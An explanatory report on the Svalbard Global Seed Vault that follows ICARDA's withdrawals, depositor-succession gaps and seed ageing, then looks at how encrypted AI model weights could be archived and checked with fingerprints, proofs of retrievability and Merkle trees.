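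By the time its last staff had to leave in 2014, ICARDA had duplicated more than 80% of its collection at Svalbard, according to *Safeguarding a global seed heritage from Syria to Svalbard* (Westengen, Lusty and colleagues, 2020). ICARDA's *Conserving vital plant genetic material* puts the number of duplicated samples at 116,484. It dates the whole shipment to 2014, but Asdal's dates of 2008 to 2014 are more plausible because ICARDA was one of the vault's first depositors.

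### The withdrawals and the regrowth

In October 2015 ICARDA became the first institution to make a large withdrawal from the vault. It took 38,073 samples that year, 54,354 in 2017 and 24,057 in 2019. The total, 116,484, is the number ICARDA says it had deposited, so it seems to have withdrawn all of them.

ICARDA probably spread the withdrawals over four years because regrowing seed is slow, and seed that staff did not yet have time to sow was safer in Norway. Staff must plant each sample in its own plot, keep it from crossing with its neighbours, then harvest, dry and pack it.

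The new gene banks were in Morocco and at Terbol, in Lebanon's Bekaa Valley. The builders were finishing the two cold stores just as workers brought in the first harvest from the Svalbard seed, according to Martin in *Something Worth Fighting For*. *A new dawn in Lebanon* (2016), a blog post by a guest at the Terbol opening, describes a team of Lebanese and Syrians rebuilding the collection. Mariana Yazbek, who manages the Terbol gene bank, recalled in New Lines' *From Syria to Lebanon, Saving the Seeds That Could Save Humanity* that setting it up took five years, and that she and her colleagues became architects, engineers and interior designers.

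Terbol also suited the plants, because crop wild relatives may grow well only in certain places and many of them come from the Fertile Crescent, where Terbol lies. Ahmed Amri, then head of ICARDA's genetic resources section, said in CGIAR's *Regenerating crop wild relatives in the Fertile Crescent* (2018) that there was no better place in the world to regrow them.

ICARDA started sending fresh seed back to Svalbard in spring 2017, before it had finished withdrawing its old seed. At the end of 2025 it had 124,658 samples in the vault, about 8,000 more than it had withdrawn, and it added 1,172 in June 2026. NordGen's total counts regrown and newly collected samples together, so it doesn't prove that every withdrawn sample was replaced.

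ICARDA permanently lost fewer than 2,000 samples, or a little over 1% of its collection, according to Zakaria Kihel, who leads its genetic resources team. He said that looters and vandals had wrecked the site at Tel Hadya and that the original collection was gone. His comments come from a report by Syria's state news agency, relayed by the Italian trade agency (ITA, 2026). *Genebanks at Risk*, a study of the hazards that gene banks face, says only that duplicates at Svalbard and other international gene banks restored "part of" the collection. In both accounts, gene banks besides Svalbard helped restore it. If Svalbard had about four-fifths of the samples and ICARDA lost only 1%, the other gene banks must have supplied most of the remaining fifth.

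The rescue let ICARDA rebuild its collection and resume sending seed from its new sites to breeders and researchers around the world. But while it was rebuilding, a breeder who wanted one of its barleys could not get it from Svalbard, because Norway had no right to open the packet. The breeder had to find another gene bank with a copy or wait for ICARDA's harvest.

ICARDA is also working in Syria again. Food Online (2026) reported in June on a training course at ICARDA's new seed-health laboratory in Aleppo and at the Tel Hadya research station. The Crop Trust says ICARDA can now use the rebuilt collection to re-establish its Syrian gene bank, but Yazbek expects the Lebanese gene bank to stay.

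### Was it the only withdrawal?

Asdal's 2025 paper calls ICARDA's case "the first and only withdrawal". It is the only one after a disaster, but NordGen's records also list two small withdrawals for routine regrowth. NordGen took out three of its barley samples in 2014, and the Swiss institute Agroscope took out seven rye samples in 2019. The records also contain corrections covering 53 samples. In 2020 ICARDA pulled 40 samples from a shipment before it left, in 2023 NordGen struck off twelve of its own samples that were missing, and in 2025 a badly sealed packet from Nigeria was removed. ICARDA's withdrawal accounts for all but 63 of the 116,547 samples that NordGen has subtracted from its register.

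There is no sign of another large withdrawal in 2026. Svalbard Global Seed Vault's *Safeguarding Seeds for the Future* gave the spring total as 1,385,898 samples. That figure plus the 15,387 samples that arrived in June equals the total the Crop Trust announced afterwards. In August, N1 still listed three withdrawals, all by ICARDA.

Other gene banks have been in serious trouble without withdrawing seeds from the vault to rebuild their collections. Staff at Sudan's gene bank rescued seeds from the civil war in 2024, and NordGen dried and packed them again in its laboratory in Sweden before 1,884 samples went into the vault in February 2025. Sudan sent another 982 in June 2026, while it was still rebuilding its collection at home. NordGen's records to the end of 2025 show no Sudanese withdrawal.

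Ukraine also used the vault during a war, but for only a small part of its collection. According to Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine transfers samples from national seed collection to Global Seed Vault*, Ukraine sent 773 samples to Svalbard in its first deposit since Russia's full-scale invasion. It had already moved 51,000 samples to the west of the country. Interfax-Ukraine also reports that about 10% of the national collection of 154,300 "has already been transferred", but this can't refer to Svalbard alone. NordGen listed 2,782 Ukrainian samples at the end of 2025, and the new deposit would bring Svalbard's share to little more than 2%.

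*Genebanks at Risk* reports that a flood in 2011 destroyed some of the 20,000 unique rice samples in Thailand's national gene bank. Thailand had nothing in the vault to withdraw, because no Thai institution had signed a contract with the vault until March 2013.

### What one rescue can prove

ICARDA's case is good evidence on several practical points. Norway returned the boxes on three occasions. The seeds crossed borders legally, and enough were alive for ICARDA to rebuild a working collection. ICARDA could then deposit seeds in the vault again under the same rules. None of this was certain in 2008, and it should reassure a gene bank deciding whether to trust the vault.

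But ICARDA was close to an ideal claimant. It had signed the contract itself and was still the same organisation when it asked for its seeds, though NordGen's list of depositors shows a Lebanese code for it beside the old Syrian one. As far as published accounts show, nobody else claimed the boxes or asked Norway to withhold them. Norway never had to decide whether another claimant was ICARDA's lawful successor, or whether a hostile government was entitled to seeds that its country's scientists had deposited before a coup.

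ICARDA also kept the staff who knew what the boxes contained. They could tell Norway which boxes to send, and they knew how to grow a wild lentil without letting it cross with the one in the next plot. If ICARDA had closed in 2014, its 116,484 samples would have stayed frozen in Norway, and nobody could have used them until Norway was satisfied that someone had the right to collect them.

The ICARDA case provides little evidence about very long storage, because the oldest seeds withdrawn had been in the vault for at most eleven years. Since only one gene bank has used the vault to recover from a disaster, there is no way to estimate how often such recoveries would succeed. Depositors would learn more from a recovery by a poorer institution, or by one whose claim to the seeds was disputed, than from a fourth withdrawal by ICARDA.

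### Black-box storage elsewhere

Svalbard's depositors must keep another backup elsewhere, and CGIAR, the network of international crop centres that includes ICARDA, has adopted this as its own standard. *A Critical Review of the Current Global Ex Situ Conservation System* explains that CGIAR centres should duplicate the seed they keep in long-term storage at two outside locations, one of which is Svalbard. When the review appeared, 73% of the centres' seed samples met that standard.

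The second location is usually another gene bank. The US national facility in Fort Collins, Colorado, keeps sealed duplicates for other institutions and is also the second-largest depositor at Svalbard, with 156,950 samples. South Korea's agricultural gene bank likewise stores duplicates for other countries and has sent more than 48,000 samples of its own to Svalbard. A separate Korean vault, at the Baekdudaegan arboretum, specialises in wild plants. A gene bank generally hosts another's duplicates under an agreement between the two, so the terms can vary, whereas Norway offers every depositor the same contract.

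ICARDA also hosts black-box deposits. ITA's report mentions about 4,500 samples in its long-term "Black Box" system, but doesn't explain who owns them or who may take them out. In the 1990s, Iraqi scientists sent seeds to ICARDA in Aleppo for safekeeping. Syria Direct's *بذور في مواجهة القنابل* (2026) recounts that looters stripped Iraq's own seed bank after the American invasion of 2003, and thousands of local seeds were lost. That loss made sending a copy abroad look wise, but in 2014 ICARDA's staff had to abandon the building that had received the seeds.

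Before 2010, Syria's national gene bank kept its backup at a research centre in Aleppo, its head of genetic resources told the state news agency SANA for its report *البنك الوراثي في سوريا*. In 2012 the gene bank had to leave its main site in Douma, near Damascus, and by then the war had also reached Aleppo. Storing a backup nearby is convenient but can expose it to the same war as the main collection.

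Dry cold storage doesn't suit every crop. Coconut and cocoa seeds die when dried, and most edible bananas have no seeds at all. Gene banks keep such crops as living plants, or as shoot tips frozen in liquid nitrogen at about −196 °C. One gene bank can store frozen tissue for another under black-box rules, but the host has to do much more than at Svalbard. According to the Crop Trust, rock and permafrost would keep the vault's seeds frozen even without power. Liquid nitrogen slowly boils away, so the host has to keep topping up the tank or the tissue is ruined.

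### Water in the tunnel

In the vault's first years, meltwater and rain got into the entrance tunnel every summer, despite the rock and permafrost. The tunnel is about 80 metres long and leads to the three seed chambers. Norway installed pumps at its lower end. In October 2016, after unusually warm weather and heavy rain, more water came in than ever before. It ran about 15 metres down the tunnel and froze there, well short of the seeds.

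By 2019 Norway's contractors had finished the new watertight tunnel, moved heat-producing equipment out of it and dug drainage ditches on the hillside. They also put up a separate building for new cooling machines and added surveillance systems. Asdal expects Arctic warming to increase the vault's electricity use but not to endanger the seeds.

The flood was embarrassing for a building meant to last for centuries, but Norway handled it well. It owned the tunnel, could see the problem and had the money to fix it. It did not need depositors' permission because the repair did not require opening any boxes.

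### Seeds that grow old

Norway can't deal with ageing seeds in the same way. Cold, dry storage slows ageing but doesn't stop it. Before the vault opened, scientists estimated that seeds of most major crops would last for hundreds of years there. Some species die much sooner, and seed that was weak when it went in will not recover. Under the contract, the owner has to notice the decline and send replacements.

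When too few of the seeds in a gene bank's own store still sprout, the gene bank grows a new crop and sends some of the harvest to Svalbard. NordGen removes whole boxes rather than single packets, so the old packet stays in Svalbard until the gene bank has replaced every sample in its box.

Some gene banks have begun sending newer seed, but much of the old seed has yet to be replaced. NordGen's records show that no box left the vault between 2020 and 2025, so it appears that no depositor finished replacing one in those years. More than 650,000 samples, nearly half of the vault's contents at the end of 2025, had been there since 2012 or earlier. Most of them may still be healthy, but NordGen warns that replacement will need more attention and money in the coming years. In 2025 the vault's advisers recommended a clear procedure for telling depositors when new seed is due. A gene bank that needed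 a foreign grant to make its first deposit will need another grant, as well as a reminder, to replace it.

The separate test boxes let gene banks directly test seed that has been stored at Svalbard. But so few gene banks have sent these boxes that most depositors still infer the condition of their Svalbard seed from how seed keeps in their own freezers.

NordGen's hundred-year experiment should make those inferences more reliable. Six gene banks supplied seed from five varieties of each crop, grown over three years. This should help the researchers tell how much a seed's lifespan depends on its genes and how much on the season in which it grew. The pandemic and export paperwork slowed the work, and the last samples only went into the vault in 2025, five years before the first test is due. Each test box contains a paper report with the seeds' original germination rate and moisture content,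 and instructions for whoever does the later tests.

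## What happens to deposited seeds when their owner disappears?

If a depositor disappears, Norway may give its boxes to an institution that has lawfully taken over its property. Norway's contract with depositors has no rule for seeds whose owner left no successor. Nobody may receive those seeds under the contract, and they would probably stay on the shelf until they died. No such case is known at Svalbard. Depositors have merged, changed their names and kept working through wars, but in the cases on record somebody still had authority over the seeds.

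### The gap in the contract

Under the Norwegian Ministry of Agriculture and Food's standard contract, Norway can send the boxes to the owner, its successor, or anyone the depositor names, but a gene bank that has closed can't name anyone. The seeds don't become Norway's either, because the deposit gave Norway no property rights.

The 2004 study by Noragric and Nordic Gene Bank planned for nuclear war, civil strife and terrorism, any of which could destroy a gene bank's staff and records as well as its freezer. But neither the study nor its annexes addressed who would ask for the seeds afterwards. The 2013 revision changed only the contract's wording, and gene banks that had already signed did not have to sign again, according to the Svalbard Global Seed Vault's ten-year report. The older contracts, which cover most of the big international centres, therefore probably have the same gap.

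The vault's advisory panel would be a natural place to raise the question of missing owners, since FAO says its mandate includes legal issues. The published highlights of the panel's 2025 meeting cover security, backups and the replacement of old seed. The panel recommended sending reminders to depositors, but these will work only if a depositor still has someone to read them.

A depositor could deal with the problem in advance, because the contract lets Norway follow the depositor's instructions and doesn't require the depositor to give them at the moment of withdrawal. A gene bank could write today that a named colleague abroad should receive its boxes if it ever closes. It is unclear whether that instruction would still bind Norway once the gene bank no longer existed, so a formal amendment, which Article 5.2 allows if both sides agree in writing, would be safer. Gene banks that store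 duplicates for one another have more freedom to write their own terms. CGIAR's *Safety Deposit Agreement*, a model contract for that purpose, offers alternative wordings in several places.

The international centres, whose seeds fill more than half of the vault's occupied space, have some protection outside the contract. Under Article 15 of the Treaty, if war or another event threatens one of their collections, the Treaty's secretary must help to evacuate or transfer it, as far as possible and with the approval of the country where it is held. This would give Norway an obvious official to consult if a centre collapsed, although the article does not make the secretary the owner of any boxes in Norway. Small national gene banks and village seed networks have no equivalent protection.

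### When the owner merges or changes its name

Mergers have caused little trouble so far. In March 2007, the Nordic Gene Bank signed the agreement to run the vault. Asdal recounts that it merged the following year with Nordic programmes for farm animals and forest trees to form NordGen. NordGen took over the gene bank's seeds and its job as operator, and NordGen's *Annual Progress Report 2008* treats the 2007 agreement as the source of NordGen's own duties.

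Other depositors have gone through similar changes. In its list for the end of 2025, NordGen marks seven entries as transferred to another institute code, in South Korea, Sudan, Uganda, Portugal, Chile, Australia and Costa Rica. It seems to have used two methods. For South Korea and Uganda, it confirmed a new code for a depositor that had already signed. In Australia, a South Australian research institute signed in 2013, and its entry now points to the Australian Pastures Genebank, which signed its own contract in 2016. NordGen does not explain what proof it required for these changes. Perhaps it needed very little, since most of the transfers were between public bodies in the same country and nobody objected.

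The list can also go out of date. It still has 25 samples under the name of Greece's national agricultural research foundation, which the Greek government merged into a larger body in 2011, the year the foundation signed. France's two samples are under INRA, which became part of a new institute, INRAE, in 2020. One NordGen report records a 2025 deposit from the Czech Agrifood Research Center but lists the Czech depositor under its old name, the Crop Research Institute. An old name does no harm while people remember who took over, but after thirty years and a second merger, an official in Oslo might need to research which institution is the successor.

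A merger may leave legal ownership unchanged even when it looks complete to the public. The international centre CIAT, in Colombia, joined with Bioversity International to form the Alliance, which by 2020 had a representative on the advisory panel, according to Svalbard Global Seed Vault's *SGSV 2020 Annual brief* (2021). Five years later, NordGen still listed CIAT as the owner of 58,406 samples. That listing may well be correct, because the two centres combined their management but appear to have kept separate legal identities, in which case CIAT still exists and has no successor.

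### When the country changes

The depositor is usually an institute, not a state, so a revolution or a new border does not automatically change who owns the seeds. Some of today's depositors survived such upheavals before the vault opened. Germany's main gene bank, at Gatersleben, belonged to the East German academy of sciences and reopened as a new institute in 1992, after reunification. The Uzbek institute that now deposits at Svalbard began as a branch of the Vavilov Institute in Leningrad. The breakup of the Soviet Union left the two institutes in different countries, Uzbekistan and Russia, and each now has its own contract with Norway.

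The vault's register lists seeds from 229 countries and territories, some of which no longer exist. Asdal explains that gene banks tend to keep the original name of the country where they collected a sample, even after the country splits or changes its name. The label records where the plant came from and the contract identifies who deposited it, so a packet labelled with a former country still has an owner.

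Norway would have a harder decision if a depositor survived a change of regime but the new rulers had no clear right to speak for it. Myanmar could raise this problem. Norway's gift of space for orchids reflected its long friendship with the democracy movement, which was in government when a Myanmar ministry signed the contract in 2016. The army overthrew the elected government in February 2021. At the end of 2025, the ministry had 491 orchid samples in the vault. If it asked for its boxes back, it would be the depositor named in the contract and would not have to give a reason. Norway could refuse only by arguing that the people asking did not lawfully represent the ministry, and the contract has no test for that.

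A similar problem could arise in Sudan, where the paramilitary force fighting the army announced a rival government in 2025. Two sets of officials might one day claim authority over the national gene bank.

The Bank of England faced a dispute of this kind over about $2 billion of gold it stored for Venezuela's central bank. From 2019 two men claimed to be Venezuela's president, and each claimed the right to appoint the central bank's managers. The British courts had to decide whose orders the Bank of England should follow, and their decision depended largely on which president the British government recognised. A Norwegian court might take the same approach to seeds. The outcome would then depend partly on Norway's foreign ministry, which is awkward because the vault's advisers stress that it is non-political.

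If a country split in two, both halves might claim the old national collection. Governments have no settled general rule for this. A 1983 convention on dividing the property of a state that has broken up has not taken effect because too few governments have ratified it. The two halves could agree to share the boxes. If they didn't, the arbitration clause in Norway's contract might not help, since it covers disputes between the parties and at least one claimant would never have signed. Norway's safest course would be to keep the boxes frozen until the claimants settled or a court ruled.

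### When the gene bank closes

When an institution closes in an orderly way, someone still has authority over its property while it winds up. That person, perhaps a ministry official or a court-appointed liquidator, can transfer ownership of the seeds to another gene bank, tell Norway where to send them, or ask Norway to destroy them. The danger is that this person doesn't know about the boxes. Spare seeds stored abroad produce no storage bills and would fetch little at a sale, so they could easily be left off the inventory.

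Britain's vegetable gene bank survived the closure of its owner, Horticulture Research International, a public research body that the government broke up in 2004. The gene bank passed to the University of Warwick along with the rest of the site at Wellesbourne. The university signed Norway's contract in 2018 and now has 1,376 samples in the Svalbard vault. The transfer came before there were any Svalbard boxes. A similar transfer today should mention the boxes explicitly, since a deed that covers only the buildings and "the collection stored there" might leave the Norwegian copies with the dissolved body.

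If several institutions inherit parts of a collection when its owner is wound up, they may have to divide boxes too. Under the contract, gene banks should fill each box, where feasible, with seeds of the same species and age, so that the whole box needs replacing at once. Keeping species separate would also help if the wheat went to one new owner and the beans to another.

Some countries' laws provide an owner of last resort. In England, property that a company still owns when it is dissolved passes to the Crown. If the company had deposited seeds, Norway might find that the Crown was its successor in title. This makes ownerless seeds rarer than the contract alone would suggest. But the government lawyer responsible for the property would still need to learn that the boxes existed and find a gene bank willing to take them.

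### When nobody answers

An institution can also exist legally when no one can act for it. Its director may have fled, its building may be behind a front line, and its ministry may have stopped replying to letters. ICARDA never reached that point in Syria, and staff in Sudan and Ukraine could still send new seeds during the fighting.

Norway might take years to notice that a depositor had stopped communicating. Storage is free, so no missed payment would alert it, and long gaps between deposits are normal. According to NordGen, only the American organisation Seed Savers Exchange has sent seeds every year since 2008. An agricultural institute in Skopje, North Macedonia, signed a contract in June 2008 but had sent no seeds by the end of 2025. If its contract has the usual ten-year term, it renewed automatically in 2018.

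Automatic renewal would protect an absent depositor in the same way, since nobody has to do anything for the boxes to stay. Even if a contract can't renew itself with a dissolved organisation, as a lawyer might argue, the boxes would still be somebody's property and Norway would still be looking after them.

If the Ministry wanted to end the arrangement, it could give notice that it would not renew, though it might have no address to write to. It could also argue that the depositor was in breach, because a gene bank that has stopped working can't supply seeds to breeders. The Ministry could then terminate the deposit under Article 4.4, but it would have to pay for the return and would have no one to return the seeds to. It couldn't destroy them either, because that requires written notice from the depositor.

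Norway would therefore do best to leave the boxes alone, which would be cheap. The vault costs roughly 25 euro cents per sample per year to run, or about €2,700 a year for the average depositor's seeds. Removing them would save less than that, because the building has to stay cold anyway. The vault also doesn't need the shelf space, since about two-thirds of its capacity is unused.

Waiting is bad for the seeds, however, because nobody would be growing replacements. A depositor that returned after ten years might find its barley in good condition, but after a century or two, the seed Norway is storing might be dead and the depositor forgotten.

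### How the law treats things that nobody claims

Norwegian law governs the contract, but its familiar rules on unclaimed things fit the seeds badly. The lost-property act of 1953 covers things that one person has lost and another has found, but NordGen knows where every box is and who deposited it. Another act of the same year lets repairers and similar businesses sell goods that their customers never collect, which is a poor fit for a ministry that stores seeds for free. Under an act of 1966, a person who possesses a movable thing for ten years in the honest belief that he owns it can become its owner. The Ministry can't claim to believe that, because it has signed a contract stating that the deposit gives it no property rights.

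Norway would not acquire the seeds just by waiting. A court might find that the depositor had abandoned them, or that they now belonged to the depositor's home country, but the contract has no terms to guide that decision.

Banks have a much clearer procedure. In the United States, when a customer stops paying rent on a safe-deposit box, the bank writes to the customer's last known address. After a period set by state law, it may drill out the lock, usually in front of a witness, then list the contents and store them. If nobody claims them for several more years, often three to five, the bank hands them to the state. The state may sell them and hold the money for the owner or the heirs, who can usually claim it long afterwards.

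A seed vault could copy most of this. It could require each depositor to confirm every few years that it still existed, and treat repeated silence as a reason to search for a successor. Selling the seeds would make no sense, because old seeds are worth little money and the owner would want the seeds back, not the proceeds. The American model act on unclaimed property, revised in 2016, has an exception closer to what a seed vault needs. It forbids states to sell military medals and allows them to place the medals with a veterans' organisation or a public body, which holds them for the owner. Norway could similarly pass an absent depositor's seeds to a working gene bank, to regrow and keep until someone proved a right to them, but its present contract does not permit this.

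### What has happened to collections without an institution

Outside Svalbard, whether an orphaned collection survived has usually depended on whether another institution could take it quickly and had permission to do so.

In Afghanistan, scientists hid part of the national seed collection in houses in Ghazni and Jalalabad during the wars of the 1990s. In 2002, researchers found that looters had tipped out the seeds and taken the jars. Hiding the collection had kept it from armies, but no institution was left to guard it. No Afghan gene bank appears among Svalbard's depositors, though international centres store seeds collected earlier in the country.

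Microbe collections are in some ways easier to move, because a freezer can hold thousands of strains in tubes. The Fungal Genetics Stock Center, which supplies laboratories with moulds for research, moved from the University of Missouri–Kansas City to Kansas State University in 2014 and kept sending out strains. It had a willing new host and staff who knew what was in the tubes.

A hospital collection in Pittsburgh had much the same advantages but did not survive. Victor Yu and Janet Stout had spent nearly thirty years collecting samples of the bacteria that cause Legionnaires' disease at a hospital run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The hospital closed their laboratory in 2006. While they were trying to move the samples to the University of Pittsburgh, hospital managers had thousands of them destroyed. A congressional committee later investigated and criticised the destruction.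 The collection still had an owner, and part of the difficulty was that the managers controlled it while the people who valued it did not. Norway's rule against destroying seeds without the owner's notice would have prevented this if the hospital had been only a host, but it would not have helped against an owner who wanted the samples gone.

Private collections often run into trouble earlier, when an amateur collector grows old and looks for someone to take over. The vault doesn't accept seeds from individuals and advises them to approach a gene bank, which may then send a duplicate to Svalbard. According to the Svalbard Global Seed Vault's ten-year report, some collectors had trouble finding any gene bank that would take their seeds. Regrowing and testing a collection costs money every year, so even a donated one can be expensive to keep. Finding a gene bank to take an orphaned deposit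 at Svalbard might be just as hard, even after the legal questions were settled.

### Does the variety die with its owner?

A depositor's crops may survive its disappearance, because the conditions in the Svalbard Global Seed Vault's *Depositors* require a home collection and a duplicate at another gene bank. If the owner disappears and Norway can't release the boxes, breeders can look for the duplicate.

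Several copies of a deposited variety may exist elsewhere. The 2004 study estimated that the world's gene banks held more than 6 million samples, of which only 1 to 2 million were distinct, so each variety had three to six copies on average. Breeders and collectors have shared seeds for generations, so many of these copies belong outright to other gene banks, which can use them without anyone's permission.

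Averages can understate the risk to a variety that only one gene bank ever collected. Its required duplicate may also be in a black box elsewhere, and the second host would then need permission from the same missing owner. The vault also relies on the depositor's word that the duplicate exists. If an institution fails slowly, through years of unpaid salaries and broken freezers, the seeds in its home collection may die well before anyone declares the institution closed.

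The public records should survive better than the institution. NordGen's public register gives the species, country of origin and accession number of nearly every sample, and Genesys, a worldwide database of gene bank holdings, uses those numbers to show which samples have a copy at Svalbard. A rescuer could therefore find out what was in the boxes and search for the same accession elsewhere. But the register lacks most of the information that makes a sample useful to a breeder. It might identify a packet as Sudanese barley harvested in 2009, but if the owner's files were lost, nobody would know that this barley could tolerate salty soil until someone grew it again.

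If the last living copy of a variety were in a box whose depositor had disappeared, Norway could open the box. NordGen says only its staff may handle the boxes, and nothing physical prevents them from cutting open a foil packet and sending the seeds to be planted. NordGen's seed laboratory in Sweden could do much of the work. Opening the packet would break the contract's promise to keep it sealed, but a depositor that no longer existed could not sue.

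The greater harm would be to the trust of the other 130 depositors, some of which joined because Norway had promised never to do this. Norway could reduce that harm by searching publicly for a successor first and asking the Treaty's governing body to support the rescue. Most gene banks would probably forgive a host that broke a seal to save a crop from extinction. Norway has that choice only because the seeds are protected by nothing more than a promise and a foil packet. A host that held an encrypted file without the key could not rescue its contents, however good the reason.

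## Can AI weights be sealed and checked without being opened?

A developer can seal weights more tightly than a gene bank can seal seeds. If the developer encrypts the file before handing it over, the host can store it, copy it and prove that it is intact without being able to read it. But these checks only show that the file hasn't changed since it was deposited. A file of random noise would also pass them, so somebody has to examine the model before the developer encrypts it. The developer then has to keep the key safe, because the weights can't be recovered from the deposit without it.

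### Encryption in place of foil

Encryption scrambles a file with a key, a large random number, so that only someone who has the key can unscramble it. A developer would probably use AES-256, a cipher that the American government adopted as a standard in 2001. It allows about 10^77 different keys, far too many to try them all. The developer would pick a key at random, encrypt the weights on its own machines and send the scrambled file to the host. It would keep the key, which is 32 bytes long and can be written down on paper.

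NordGen could open the packets at Svalbard but has promised not to, whereas a host storing encrypted AI weights cannot read them without the key. Whoever holds the key has control in practice, even if someone else has legal title. The owner still needs the host's cooperation, because the key is useless if the host refuses to return the file.

The host also learns less about an encrypted model than about a box of seeds. The X-ray at Longyearbyen airport can show that a box contains seeds, but an encrypted model looks like random digits, as does an encrypted collection of photographs. The host can measure the file's size but can't tell what it contains.

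Encryption lets the owner destroy a deposit on its own. At Svalbard, an owner who wants its seeds destroyed has to ask the Ministry to do it. The owner of an encrypted file can destroy every copy of the key, which makes every copy of the file useless at once, including backups the host has forgotten about. That would help a developer that discovered an old model was dangerous, but a careless employee could also destroy the keys by accident.

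Theft is harder to notice than it would be with seeds. A stolen box leaves a gap on the shelf, but a thief can copy an encrypted file and leave the original in place. The thief can then wait, perhaps for decades, until the key leaks or mathematicians find a weakness in the cipher. Encrypting the deposit again with a better cipher would not protect the stolen copy. AES-256 has held up well so far, and the known quantum algorithms would weaken it without making it practical to break. A large quantum computer could break some of the older methods that organisations use to send keys to each other, so it would be safer to deliver the key by hand.

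### How large is the file, and what does storage cost?

A model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. Developers rarely publish the sizes of closed models, but some open models are now about this large. According to Interconnects' article *GLM-5.3*, the recent model of that name from the Chinese company Z.ai has about 750 billion parameters, a third as many as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. At two bytes per parameter, GLM-5.3 would take up about 1.5 terabytes and Kimi K3 about 4.5.

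Developers often round each weight to one byte or less so that a model runs on fewer chips. Nobody can recover the original weights from the rounded file, so a developer should deposit the most precise version it has, along with the rounded version if that is what the public used.

For years, Amazon has charged about 2.3 cents per gigabyte per month for ordinary cloud storage, or about $550 a year for one copy of a 2-terabyte file. Its cheapest archive service, which takes hours to return a file, has charged about a tenth of a cent, or $24 a year for the same file. Over thirty years, three archive copies would cost about $2,100, and a single copy in ordinary storage would cost about $16,500. The proof-of-retention proposal's estimate of $10,000 for the same period is between the two, so it seems reasonable.

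### What else has to go in

Besides the code, tokenizer and numerical library, the developer needs to include the settings that fix the number and size of the layers, and the exact markers required around each message. A chat model may produce poor answers if these markers are wrong, and a later engineer might blame the weights.

Software is the part most likely to stop working. A program written for one generation of chips may not run on the next, and a software library may depend on dozens of others. A complete copy of the software environment helps for some years, but for longer periods the developer should add a plain, layer-by-layer description of the arithmetic that an engineer could use to write a new program. This takes little work because the calculation, though long, is repetitive. Programmers have written working programs for small open models in under a thousand lines of code.

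The deposit should also contain a test. The developer can record a few hundred prompts, the model's probabilities for the next piece of text after each, and the answers it gives with randomness turned off. Anyone who restores the model can run the same prompts and compare the results. Small differences may appear because chips round numbers differently, but a wrong tokenizer or a damaged layer would be obvious. Gene banks similarly sprout a few seeds to check that a sample is still alive, although running a model doesn't use it up.

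A developer could leave out the extra numbers that the training program keeps for each weight. They are needed only to continue training from the same point and can make the file several times larger. The developer might also leave out the training data, because it is much larger and may include copyrighted or private material.

The code may be as sensitive as the weights, since it can reveal how the company builds its models. In a report on protecting such knowledge, RAND, an American research institute, calls it "algorithmic insights" and finds it harder to protect than weights because it is spread around a company, in people's heads as well as in files. A developer should therefore encrypt the code too, but leave one document unencrypted that names the cipher and explains how to decrypt the file with the key. Otherwise, people who had the right key in fifty years' time might not know how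 to use it.

### Moving to new media and software

Hard drives often fail within ten years. Magnetic tape can last about thirty, but a new tape drive usually reads only the last one or two generations of cartridges, so compatible drives may become unavailable before the tape wears out. A host therefore has to copy its files to new media every few years. It can do this without the key, because copying an encrypted file doesn't require decrypting it.

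The host can therefore keep the weights in good condition after the owner has stopped paying attention, which Norway can't do for seeds.

Copying can go wrong, however. In *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, Ateniese, Burns and colleagues list mistakes made while moving data to new systems among the dangers to long-term archives, and note that changing a single bit may destroy an encrypted file. The damage depends on the method of encryption. A sensible developer would encrypt the weights in many separate chunks, so that an error could affect only one.

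The host can't update the software inside a sealed deposit. If the code needs a new version to run on new chips, the owner has to update its own copy and send a replacement. An owner that neglected this would still have its weights, but restoring them would get harder each decade.

Film avoids most of the copying. At the Arctic World Archive, Piql stores files as patterns of tiny dots on polyester film. It expects the film to last at least 500 years in good conditions, though nobody has been able to test it for that long. GitHub's 21 terabytes of code fill 186 reels, about 113 gigabytes per reel, so a 2-terabyte model would need 18 reels. The archive also holds decoding instructions that a person can read with a magnifying glass. It already contains some machine-learning models, which an Australian government agency built to study subjects such as bushfires.

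Film could hold an encrypted file as easily as open-source code, but it is less suitable for a sealed deposit. Staff have to fetch a reel by hand and scan it to check the contents, so frequent checks are impractical. The owner also can't re-encrypt a reel, so if the cipher became weak, they would have to order new reels and trust the archive to destroy the old ones. Film is probably best as a spare copy of files that are also on ordinary disks.

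### How a fixity check works

A fixity check uses a fingerprint of the file, which is a number calculated from its entire contents. SHA-256, for example, produces a 256-bit number. Changing any part of the file gives a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one. The owner records the fingerprint on the day of the deposit. Years later, the host calculates it again and compares the two.

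Reading a 2-terabyte file from one hard drive takes a little over two hours, so a host could easily do this every month. But an outsider would have to trust the host's report, because a host that had lost the file could repeat the old fingerprint.

Juels and Kaliski, in *PORs*, a 2007 paper that introduced "proofs of retrievability", describe a simple way to prevent this:

1. Before the deposit, the owner makes up a secret number, mixes it with the file and calculates the fingerprint of the mixture.
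2. The owner keeps the secret number and the fingerprint, and sends only the file to the host.
3. To check the file, the owner reveals the secret number and asks the host for the fingerprint.
4. The host can calculate the right answer only if it still has the whole file.

The owner can use each secret number only once, because the host could save the answer. Juels and Kaliski considered the method to require too many resources, since the owner needs a new number for every check and the host has to read the entire file each time. This is a serious objection for a cloud company with billions of files, but it hardly matters for one retired model. The numbers and answers for fifty yearly checks would take up about three kilobytes, and the host would spend two hours a year reading the disk.

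### Checking a sample of the file

More elaborate methods let the host read only a small part of the file. Suppose it has lost 1% of the blocks that make up the file. A block chosen at random has a 99% chance of being intact. If an auditor asks for *c* random blocks, the chance that at least one is missing is:

P = 1 − 0.99^c

With 459 blocks, the chance that all of them are intact is about 0.0099, so the auditor finds the loss about 99% of the time. The size of the file has almost no effect on how many blocks are needed. Ateniese and colleagues give a similar example, in which 460 blocks are enough for a 10,000-block file. A 2-terabyte file cut into 4-kilobyte blocks has nearly 500 million of them, but 459 would still be enough, so the auditor would request less than 2 megabytes.

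The auditor also needs to check that a block is correct without keeping a copy of the whole file, which a Merkle tree makes possible. The owner calculates a fingerprint of every block, then combines the fingerprints in pairs and calculates a fingerprint of each pair. The owner repeats this until only one fingerprint, called the root, is left. To check a block, the auditor needs the block, the root, and the fingerprint paired with the block's branch at each level of the tree. For 500 million blocks, that is 29 paired fingerprints. The host can supply them, because a false one would produce the wrong root.

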